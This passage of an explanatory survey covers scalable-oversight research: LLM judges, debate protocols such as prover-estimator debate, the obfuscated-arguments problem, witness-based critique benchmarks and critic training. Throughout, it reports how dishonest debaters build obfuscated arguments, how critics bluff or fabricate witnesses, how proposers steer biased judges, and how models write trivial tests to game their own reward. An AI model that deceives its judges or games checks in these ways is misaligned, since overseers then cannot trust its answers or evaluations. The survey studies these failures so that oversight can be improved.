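The second judge has its own leanings, however. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each voted on individual assertions used to grade models' work. GPT-5.4 and Claude disagreed least often of any pair, but they still split on 11.1% of their votes with no critic trying to divide them, and Gemini's vote decided those cases. Gemini passed 41.7% of assertions overall, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for Claude, so a proposer would do worse with Gemini as the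 tie-breaker than with a more lenient model.

A second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared JEV's answers with those of three other language models in 84 cases where JEV was confidently wrong. In 242 of the 252 comparisons, the other model gave the same wrong answer. Escalation helps only if the second judge is better at the particular task, not just different. GPT-6 seems to meet this condition on hard questions. When people settled 69 disputed items from a test of objective correctness for Li and colleagues, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

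Where no stronger judge exists, a developer can only give the first judge more time, tools or evidence.

All of these arrangements also depend on the judge noticing that it is unsure. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Its accuracy was 13.5 points below GPT-6's, and its confidence became a poorer guide to its mistakes. Given a randomly chosen wrong verdict and a randomly chosen right one, JEV was less confident in the wrong one 76% of the time on these pairs, compared with 84% when both answers had the same style. A critic that makes a false objection look thorough may therefore win a confident verdict, in which case the rules for ties would not apply.

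## Claims of a hidden flaw that nobody can locate

A critic can have good reason to think an answer is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. An accountant whose books show more cash than the safe contains knows that some entry is wrong, but may have to search thousands of entries to find it. A dishonest critic can make the same complaint about a correct answer, so the judge has to decide how much weight to give it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020) and had no solution to it.

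### How the problem arose

Barnes and Christiano tested debate rules on people who argued about physics puzzles. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the puzzles were hard for them. Whenever dishonest debaters found a trick, the researchers changed the rules. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so a new rule let opponents question a teammate of the debater who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Others could return to the same question indefinitely, so another rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next point of dispute.

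No change to the rules stopped the next trick, in which a dishonest debater defended a wrong answer with a long argument whose steps were nearly all true. The opponent knew the answer was wrong but couldn't find the false step. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one argument, the wrong answer, "It speeds up", followed from two subclaims, which rested on further subclaims, and so on. At the early branches nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, so the honest debater had to look over every step.

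Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones. One had around 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Experts can get into this position because their reasons for believing something often differ from any argument a layperson could follow. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may recognise the right answer quickly, but to convince a judge they have to set out a long chain of simple steps instead. Their experience may not help them find a false step in someone else's chain.

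A cleaner example comes from arithmetic, where fast tests can show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into two ranges and assert that neither range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but it can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which may be far beyond its ability. The 2018 game of counting primes below a billion avoids this difficulty only because the critic can count the primes in each half.

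Barnes and Christiano also give a method of arguing for any false conclusion F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, using new statements. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a one in four chance of being false. After seven rounds, 127 of the 128 claims are true.

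### Five checks in a hundred steps

Suppose a sound argument has 100 true steps and an obfuscated one has 99 true steps and one false one. The judge has time to check five steps and picks them at random, because neither side can say where to look. The judge has a 5% chance of finding the false step in the obfuscated argument. Otherwise, the judge sees the same thing in both cases, which is five correct steps and a critic who insists that there is a mistake elsewhere.

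If the judge initially gives the argument a 50% chance of being flawed, finding five steps correct lowers that estimate to 48.7%. The judge would have to find 89 steps correct to bring it below 10%.

The judge could ignore any complaint that doesn't identify a step. Sound arguments would then always pass, but obfuscated ones would pass 95% of the time. Requiring every objection to include a witness would also let obfuscated arguments through. If the judge instead upheld every such complaint, no obfuscated argument would pass, but a dishonest critic could defeat any sound argument too long to check.

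Accepting only a fixed share of the arguments that survive the judge's five checks doesn't help much. If the share is 60%, the judge accepts 60% of the sound arguments and 57% of the obfuscated ones. The gap is never more than five points at any percentage, so the proposer gains very little by being right. Penalties for failed objections can't do much either, because the judge upholds the dishonest critic's complaint almost as often as the honest one's.

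Random checks work better on an argument that fails only when many of its steps do. If 20 of the 100 steps must be false for the conclusion to be wrong, five checks will find a false step 68% of the time, and ten will find one 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could verify arguments that were robust in this way or short enough to search, but that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

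An honest debater might try to convince the judge that any flaw in its argument would be easy to find. That could work in the arithmetic example, since proving that a primality test is reliable is much easier than factoring. In the physics debates, the honest debater's belief might rest on an intuition from many past examples, which it can't easily pass on to the judge. The doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 avoid the problem by making the proposer write out its whole argument, but this gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of a very long argument.

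### Making the critic state probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different approach in 2025. The critic, called the estimator, states how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the proposer, called the prover, has to say which of these probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) revised the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

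1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The proposer says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
3. The critic states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the original question. If they don't match the critic's earlier figure, the proposer gains in proportion to the mismatch if it named the right direction, and loses as much if it named the wrong one.
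5. The proposer chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, and so on down.
6. In the last round the judge rules on the chosen subclaim itself. The proposer gains or loses according to how far the critic's probability was from the ruling.

The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. The proposer also gets a small starting reward, proportional to the probability that the critic first gave to the proposer's answer. The stakes rise by a fixed factor at each stage, so the judge's ruling at the end affects the payoffs most.

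The stability of an argument determines how much doubt about its conclusion can result from a small doubt about each subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. If eight of 12 studies are favourable, two of the eight would have to be wrong for the favourable studies to lose their majority. A critic who claims that two are wrong, without knowing which, gives each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion a 100% chance, so ρ is 4. If an argument is a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, the critic only has to claim that one unknown step is wrong. Each step then has a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

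### What each side earns

If the designer sets ρ to 4 and allows one round of subclaims, the starting reward is worth up to 1/16, the consistency check up to 1/4, and the judge's ruling up to 1.

In the first case, an obfuscated argument, the critic knows the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. It then says that exactly one of the 100 steps is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. These figures are consistent, so the proposer gains nothing from the consistency check. The proposer must then choose a step and say whether 99% is too high or too low. If it says too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. Saying too high also averages zero, so the critic defeats the argument without finding the flaw.

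A dishonest critic can state the same probabilities about a sound chain of 100 steps. The proposer can choose any step, say that 99% is too low, and gain 0.01 when the judge confirms the step. But the proposer has lost the starting reward of 0.0625 because of the critic's denial, so the critic gains overall by lying.

With the 12 studies, the critic loses more from this lie than it saves. To deny the conclusion consistently, it must lower its probability for each favourable study to 75%. The proposer then picks one of these studies, the judge confirms it, and the proposer gains 0.25. If the critic instead admits that the favourable studies are sound, it contradicts its denial, and the proposer gains 0.25 from the consistency check.

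| Proposer's argument | Proposer earns if the critic is honest | Proposer earns if the critic denies a true conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, based on 12 studies | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Sound, with 100 necessary steps | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| Obfuscated, with one false step in 100 | 0 | (conclusion is false) |

A critic that only has to say something is wrong risks nothing by saying it. Here the critic must spread its doubt over particular subclaims, and it is penalized for that doubt when the judge confirms one of them. The penalty for a vague accusation is therefore large against a robust argument but still small against a fragile one. The critic also cannot browbeat the judge, because it contributes only numbers.

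The designer could handle the long chain by setting ρ to 100, but the starting reward would then be only 0.0001. Splitting the chain into halves, quarters and so on doesn't help. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but the starting reward is 1/256 after seven splits. A developer would need roughly as many debates as the chain has steps before the proposer learned much from that reward.

### What the theorem guarantees

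The theorem shows that an honest proposer can guarantee itself at least the full starting reward on average, however clever the critic is, if it can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. It also shows that for any proposer, there is a critic that needs only moderately more computation and holds the proposer's average reward to about the starting reward multiplied by the share of questions the proposer answers correctly. This second result doesn't require a stable argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe.

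This lets a developer check on training without knowing the right answers. If the starting reward is 0.0625 and the proposer averages 0.05 against the best possible critic, the proposer must be right at least about 80% of the time. But a weaker critic would let it earn the same amount with worse answers, so the developer also has to know that the critic is good.

The theorem shows only that a good enough critic exists. The proof builds one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run the procedure. Their bound on the critic's size also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so adding twelve studies as subclaims in a single round would multiply the bound by about 69 billion. This is a problem because robust arguments tend to need many pieces of evidence.

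The conditions are also demanding. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy in the example with a ρ of 4 would require the proposer to know every subclaim on 799 of every 800 questions, and its arguments to be stable equally often. The guarantee holds only on average, so any one debate can still reach the wrong result.

The proposer and the critic must also have similar knowledge. A reader commenting on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens when the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. In the example above, the proposer could choose the false step, say that 99% is too high, and earn 0.99, almost 16 times the reward for honesty. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two are the same model or similar ones, and that the critic should be able to see the proposer's reasoning or context. Similar knowledge is plausible for two copies of one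 model, but a proposer much stronger than its critic would break the guarantee.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about a judge who always rates negative-sounding claims as improbable. The proposer writes and chooses the subclaims, so it could steer the debate towards ones the judge gets wrong. Irving accepted that systematic bias can break the scheme and called it a big issue. The protocol removes the critic's rhetoric, but the proposer may still be able to fool the judge.

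### Whether stable arguments exist

In the 2025 version, Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that a proposer could make an argument stable by supplying enough independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens when the pieces share a hidden weakness. Twenty studies that all relied on the same faulty instrument would be worth no more than one, and checking them individually wouldn't expose the connection. The corrected definition of stability accounts for this by assuming the worst possible pattern of errors. The 12 studies pass because the calculation already lets the critic choose which ones fail together.

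It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that depend on many pieces of imperfect evidence. In code review, a proposer could supply enough tests that its case doesn't depend on any single test.

Barnes admired the theorem but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes pointed out that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The aim then was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the protocol protects the judge by rejecting both when they are unstable. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's, thought the result should still change most people's views significantly, since they may not have realised that the only remaining problem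 was getting true arguments accepted.

Barnes seems right about the original problem. In the example, arguing honestly with a fragile argument earns 0.01 and obfuscating earns 0, so the protocol barely helps the judge tell them apart. But it improves on both simple rules, because it rejects obfuscated arguments without giving a dishonest critic an easy win over every true argument.

Barnes also saw two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in 2020 might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second is that somebody may design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would recognise which branch contained a flaw, if there were one. Irving agreed, and said that experiments since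 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges and test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, instead of whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the 2025 version of the game. They turned each question in QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, into a claim that a particular option was correct. The proposer and critic both started as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and further runs used versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the judge, ruling on the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

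Guan and Hou updated the critic after every batch of debates, using the Brier score to reward accurate probabilities. They updated the proposer only once every five batches, because in the theory the critic responds to a proposer whose strategy is fixed. They rewarded the proposer for finding subclaims where the critic's probability was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

Neither side learned much. With the smallest model, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. The larger models did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the proposer's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 50%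 at every level.

Guan and Hou report that models degenerate in two ways, by exploiting the critic's weaknesses or by settling into uninformative play. Their results support the second much better than the first. A critic that always answers 50% should be easy to beat under the published rules, because a proposer that could tell whether the last subclaim was true would gain half a point from the judge's ruling. The proposer's rewards were near or below zero, which suggests that it either couldn't tell or hadn't learned to use that ability.

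The researchers blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say the failures are structural, not a result of scale. But they also list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any training signal for good subclaims as likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't meet many of the theorem's requirements, since the subclaims were often incoherent, the critic's training objective was not simply the opposite of the proposer's, and the rulings were noisy.

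Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscation either, since they built no arguments with hidden flaws, and they write that their results don't refute the theory. The study is fair evidence that small models won't learn this game from the incentives alone. For a better test, they recommend starting with final claims that a program can check, training the critic on coherent subclaims until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both sides together and introducing hidden flaws.

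### The safety case that needs a solution

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), then at the UK's AI Security Institute, outlined one that relies on debate to reward a model for the right behaviour during training. For this to work, developers would also need a solution to obfuscated arguments, reliable human input, and some guarantee that training explores enough of what the model could do. The sketch appeared a month before Brown-Cohen and Irving announced their protocol.

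Prover-estimator debate is a candidate for the first of these. If it worked as the theorem describes, a model couldn't gain on average from arguments whose flaws neither side could find. The safety case would still have to show that the critic was close to the best possible and that the judge had no bias the proposer could exploit. Where stable arguments didn't exist, developers would get little useful work from the system and might be tempted to accept unstable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the outline has many more gaps.

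Irving, now chief scientist at the new organisation Resolution, debated scalable oversight with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to the *Transcript* that gustaf published in November, they began by looking for their largest disagreements. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. The theorem can't settle that dispute, because it assumes a reliable judge and a well-trained critic, which those institutions would have to provide.

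## Requiring objections that can be checked

Prover-estimator debate lets a critic reject an answer without finding the mistake. A judge can instead ignore any objection that comes without a witness. In the secretary puzzle, this judge would ignore a critic who only said that 128 was too low, but would listen to one who gave a possible order that the count left out.

Requiring objections that can be checked should make false ones less likely to succeed. With the manipulated judge described earlier, who upholds 70% of false objections, the penalty for a failed objection has to be more than 2.3 times the reward for a successful one to deter bluffing. If the judge insists on checking a witness and so upholds only 5% of false objections, a penalty of slightly more than a twentieth of the reward is enough. However, a critic who has good reason to doubt an answer but no witness can't win, so obfuscated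 arguments survive.

### Witnesses and verdicts

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned this rule into a full procedure for comparing models on mathematics so hard that people can't write a reliable answer key. A person may be unable to confirm that a fifty-page proof is correct, but can often tell whether one step follows from the one before.

They define a witness as an object that certifies an error and that a judge can verify using only a local excerpt of the answer. Examples are a failing test, a counterexample to a lemma, or two statements that contradict each other. A critique is a claim together with a witness. The judge has a limited budget B of time and effort, and gives one of three verdicts:

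Check(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved},

where w is the witness, q the question and a the answer. A critique is valid if the judge upholds it. An answer is critique-resilient if a given set of critics, having gone through the whole procedure, produces no valid critique showing that the answer is incorrect or too obscure to check.

Whether an answer passes therefore depends on who attacks it and who judges. The definition also rules out judge hacking by assuming that the judge never upholds an invalid witness. Real judges do make this mistake, as one did with the faulty counterexample about the star-shaped network, so requiring a witness protects the answer only if the judge checks the witness.

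### From question to ruling

In this procedure, the critic also writes the question.

1. The critic writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may attack that answer or the question itself, and a single upheld objection eliminates the question. The critic therefore can't win by asking something it can't answer.
2. The proposer answers the question, or admits that it can't and loses.
3. The critic accepts the answer, in which case the proposer wins, or objects and supplies a witness.
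4. The two debate the objection for up to five turns each, and either may concede early.
5. All the models not involved in the dispute vote on the objection. A unanimous verdict stands.
6. If the models disagree, human experts read the objection, the witness and the debate, and decide. If they can't, nobody wins and the case is discarded.

The judges must reject an objection that raises only trivial points or gives the wrong reason. If the critic calls a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case, the critic loses and the faulty proof survives. This is harsh on honest critics, but otherwise a critic could attack any doubtful answer with an invented reason and hope the judges noticed a real one.

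A valid objection succeeds even if the proposer fixes the mistake during the debate, because the judges rule on the original answer. If the proposer concedes, the judges take that as confirmation that the critic was right.

### Incorrect, ill-posed or obscure

Marro and colleagues allow three kinds of objection. The critic may say that the answer contains a specific error. Either side may say that the question is ambiguous, by giving two readings that lead to different answers, or that it is contradictory, by giving two conditions that can't both hold. If the judges agree that the question is ill-posed, they drop it and neither side gains. A proposer facing defeat would welcome that outcome, so it matters that objections to the question need this evidence.

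*Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build formally verified software, and it sets a stricter standard for objections. An agent that challenges one of its tasks must supply a machine-checked proof that the reference program fails its specification, that no program could meet a requirement, or that several requirements conflict even though a program could meet each one alone.

The remaining objection is obscurity. The critic claims that a judge can't verify the answer within its budget, and points to a specific gap, such as an undefined symbol or a major claim with no justification. If the judges agree, the critic wins even though nobody has shown that the answer is wrong, so the proposer has a duty to be clear.

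This helps with confusing answers. In the earlier example where ties counted against the critic, a confusing wrong answer earned the proposer 0.2 on average, because half the disputes ended undecided. If an obscurity objection succeeds in four out of five of those undecided disputes, the proposer's average falls to −0.6.

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) provide some evidence that clearer answers are easier to check. Their system rewrites an answer as a series of small changes to a list of established facts. Each change must rest on a citation, a computation or something stated in the problem, and a judge checks whether that justification covers the whole change. On 95 proofs with planted errors, judges caught 94.7% of the errors in this format, compared with 83.2% when they assessed each proof as a whole. For hidden assumptions, the rates were 90.6% and 62.5%. The format did not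 help judges catch arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in ordinary prose.

Clarity has a cost, though. On 185 expert-level problems, the system certified only 105 answers, and 91.4% of those were correct.

Obscurity is also the objection that a manipulative critic could most easily abuse. Every proof leaves something out, so a critic like those that Wells and colleagues trained can always point to a real gap, and the judge has to decide whether it matters. A less able judge can verify fewer answers, which gives the critic more opportunities.

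Saldivar and Slivinski use a second check to guard against quibbling. A judge that rejects a step must list every problem separately, and a filter can overturn the rejection only if every item is pedantic. One substantive problem is therefore enough to keep the rejection, however many trivial complaints are listed with it.

### Many weak claims at once

If a critic wins whenever the judge upholds at least one of its claims, it can improve its chances by making many false ones. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds each false claim 5% of the time, independently of the others. A critic that makes ten false claims wins 40% of the time, and one that makes twenty wins 64% of the time. Checking twenty claims may also use up the judge's budget.

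Marro and colleagues therefore let judges reject a critique for making too many claims. Other researchers fix the number in advance. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) requires a critic that tests programs to submit exactly five tests, and doesn't count duplicates. In the *RLAC* experiments, Wu and colleagues had the critic name one flaw per critique.

An honest critic usually loses little under such a limit, since one sound counterexample refutes an answer. It loses more when its case depends on many small points, none decisive alone. For example, a summary might slant a long report by choosing slightly loaded words in thirty places, and a critic could hardly prove that by citing just one of them.

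### Eight models and 352 questions

Marro and colleagues tried their procedure with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for 352 in all. The other seven models were to answer each question, which would have made 2,464 contests, but screening eliminated 81 questions and left 1,897 contests. Only eight of GPT-3.5's 44 questions survived, even though models had up to five attempts to write each one.

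The critics accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618, and in the other 78 contests the proposer gave no answer. The panels unanimously upheld 566 objections, unanimously rejected ten and sent 44 to people. (These add up to 620 rather than 618, so the counts must overlap or be slightly off.) The final totals imply that 593 of the 618 objections succeeded, or 96%. A judge that upheld every objection without reading it would have matched 96% of the final rulings, so the experiment hardly tested whether judges can resist false objections.

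Human experts ruled on 61 disputes in the main experiment, including 17 about the questions or their authors' answers, and on another 125 from preliminary work. The labelling took about 90 hours, or about half an hour each if that covers all 186 disputes. Every expert had at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. This is a lot of skilled time per dispute, but far less than marking every answer in full would take.

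To rank the models, Marro and colleagues assumed that an answer survives with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ)),

where β is the proposer's strength and θ the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the answer survives half the time, and if β is higher by 2, it survives 88% of the time. The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three mathematics competitions from 2025, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is less impressive than it looks. In those competitions, the four strongest models scored at least 81% and the other four less than 28%. A ranking that separated these two groups and ordered each at random would have an average correlation of about 0.76.

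Marro and colleagues also had each model, including GPT-3.5, replace the human experts. The models mostly agreed with the experts, and the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher. On their project page, Marro and colleagues infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, then human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

That inference goes too far. People had decided few of the contests, so replacing them could not have changed the rankings much. Some rulings may also have been easy because the proposer admitted the mistake. In one published dispute, the proposer gave the formula for one measure of an operator's size, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, but called it the trace norm. For an operator with eigenvalues 3 and 4, the first norm is 5 and the second is 7, so a judge can confirm the error without following the rest of the answer. After the critic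 pointed out the error, the proposer conceded. The other judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 ruled for the proposer while explaining that the concession showed the critic was right.

Most importantly, nobody had trained these critics to win. Their instructions were to verify the answer, then review their own critique for accuracy up to five times before submitting it. None of them submitted an excessive list of claims, so the rule against such lists was never applied. The experiment shows that judges can handle specific objections from critics that are trying to be accurate, but it did not test how judges would handle critics trained to fabricate witnesses.

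### Paying critics through an outside check

A developer can remove the critic's incentive to persuade the judge by rewarding the critic only when an outside check confirms its objection. Wu and colleagues did this with short biographies. The critic copied out one suspect claim and gave its sentence number. The system first checked that the claim appeared in that sentence, which catches invented quotations, and then checked it against Wikipedia. If the claim was false, the critic received 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the payoffs were reversed, so the game is still constant-sum.

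One biography was about the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. Before training, the critic wrongly denied that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it picked out the false claim that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The prayer took place in a church hall.

When the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The gains in programming were smaller. For a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, the average score across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6.

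The outside check has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, a smaller model ended up slightly less accurate than before training. Even occasional false alarms can be a problem. *RLVP* (2026) compared a fixed rule with a learned critic for detecting a model's violations during training. The critic caught every violation the rule did but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. Training worked in every run with the rule but made no progress with the critic.

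Programming tests are natural witnesses because a computer can run them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained one model both to write programs and to write tests that break them. A test earned 1 if a known correct program passed it and the program under attack failed it, and 0 otherwise. A small model almost never earned this reward at first, so they began by rewarding any test that the correct program passed. On one set of problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. When the model wrote sixteen programs and kept the one that passed most of its own tests, it succeeded 35.4% of the time.

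Xu and colleagues also calculated how much damage false tests can do. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected result, and δ the share that correctly expose a given wrong program (for whichever wrong program is hardest to expose). If N programs include at least one correct one and take K independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − α)²/2),

provided that δ is greater than α. With sixteen programs, a δ of 30% and an α of 10%, 400 tests bring this limit down to 0.5%. If α doubles to 20%, the same guarantee takes 1,600 tests. The experiments used only 16 or 32 tests per problem, too few for the formula to guarantee anything at these rates, but choosing by tests still helped.

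Wang and colleagues trained separate models to write programs and tests. They warn that if one model does both jobs and can see its own code, it may write trivial tests, because the reward it gains when its programs pass makes up for the reward it loses for writing easy tests. Half of the test writer's reward depended on its tests being valid and half on how hard they were to pass. This training produced programs at least as good as those produced by training on human-written tests. In mathematics, *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained models to propose a counterexample and then prove in Lean that it works, so no human has to judge the critic's counterexample.

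The main weakness of these methods is that they often require a known right answer. Xu and Wang both relied on a known correct program to tell good tests from bad. Wu and colleagues needed only Wikipedia for biographies, but for programming they too used reference programs, written by another model, that had passed existing tests. Developers could train critics on solved problems and then use them on unsolved ones. But a critic that had learned to find real flaws because only those were rewarded might start inventing flaws if, in further training, its reward depended on a judge it could fool.

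### Flaws without a short witness

A rule that demands witnesses can encourage a proposer to say less, which can leave the reader worse off even if every sentence is correct. When Wu and colleagues stopped training their critic, the proposer's share of correct facts rose to 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% it reached against a critic that kept learning. But it did so by leaving facts out, and the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. With the learning critic, that number rose to 21.6.

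Omissions are hard to prove by quoting part of the answer, because the evidence lies outside it. A critic can quote the original study to show that a medical summary left out a side effect, but the judge then has to decide whether the side effect mattered. Objections about taste and judgement are even harder to prove, because no counterexample can settle whether an essay is dull or a policy unwise. Marro and colleagues warn against applying their method to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

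A local check also misses any error outside the part it tests. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an organiser who checks a conference schedule by confirming that one speaker's two sessions don't overlap. The check is easy, but it can't reveal a conflict between other speakers. Saldivar and Slivinski point out that each step of an argument can also look justified when the argument starts from a misreading of "at most" as "at least", or when the meaning of a word slowly changes.

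Surviving every objection therefore doesn't make an answer right. Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions. In 160 pairs, or 4.2%, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was at least 14.5% in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. These figures miss cases where both answers contained the same mistake. Their ranking also doesn't show whether an answer survived because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error. Running the procedure again with stronger critics would catch some of those errors, but not a misconception that the critics share with the proposer.

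## Judges who check the critic, and second reviewers

Even when objections must be checkable, the judge has to check them, and judges vary a lot in how much checking they do. Elasky and colleagues measured this in their experiment with critics who were free to agree. Weaker models judged stronger ones on 976 competitive programming problems and on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The proposer answered, the critic agreed or disagreed, and each side then spoke twice. For comparison, the proposer also argued alone.

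They scored the judges by macro-F1. For one class of answers, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of answers in the class that the judge identified, FP is the number it wrongly put there, and FN is the number it missed. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of summarising what the debaters said.

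| Debaters and judge | Task | Points of macro-F1 gained from the critic | Judge checks, proposer alone | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
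| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three pairings are the ones in which the critic cut wrong acceptances. Giving the judge a simpler prompt halved the gain on programming to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a judge that verifies what the critic says and a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that gained nothing from debate, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

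Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A rebuttal helped the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment, but that critic had learned to bluff. These critics were untrained and mostly erred by approving wrong answers, so a rebuttal had few false objections to expose.

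The checking rates make the judges look slightly better than they are, because they cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers rewritten in June 2026, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to go wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that follows an honest critic this closely would probably follow a dishonest one too.

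The post also tests mathematics, where two of three pairings gained from debate. Part of that gain came from undoing the harm caused when the proposer argued alone. The Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.64 when it saw only the answer, 0.54 after the proposer argued for it, and 0.69 after a debate. For gpt-oss-20B, seeing only the answer worked as well as a debate. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments said the format sounded more like a scaffolded grader than adversarial debate. The team agreed that it isn't adversarial, so it remains unclear how these judges would handle a critic that is trying to win.

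### Tone, explanations and severity labels

A critic trying to win can freely change its tone. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged each one with a different answer taken from another model. In a separate test, they showed each model both answers together and asked which was better.

| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
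|---|---|---|
| Formal challenge, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| Formal challenge, full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
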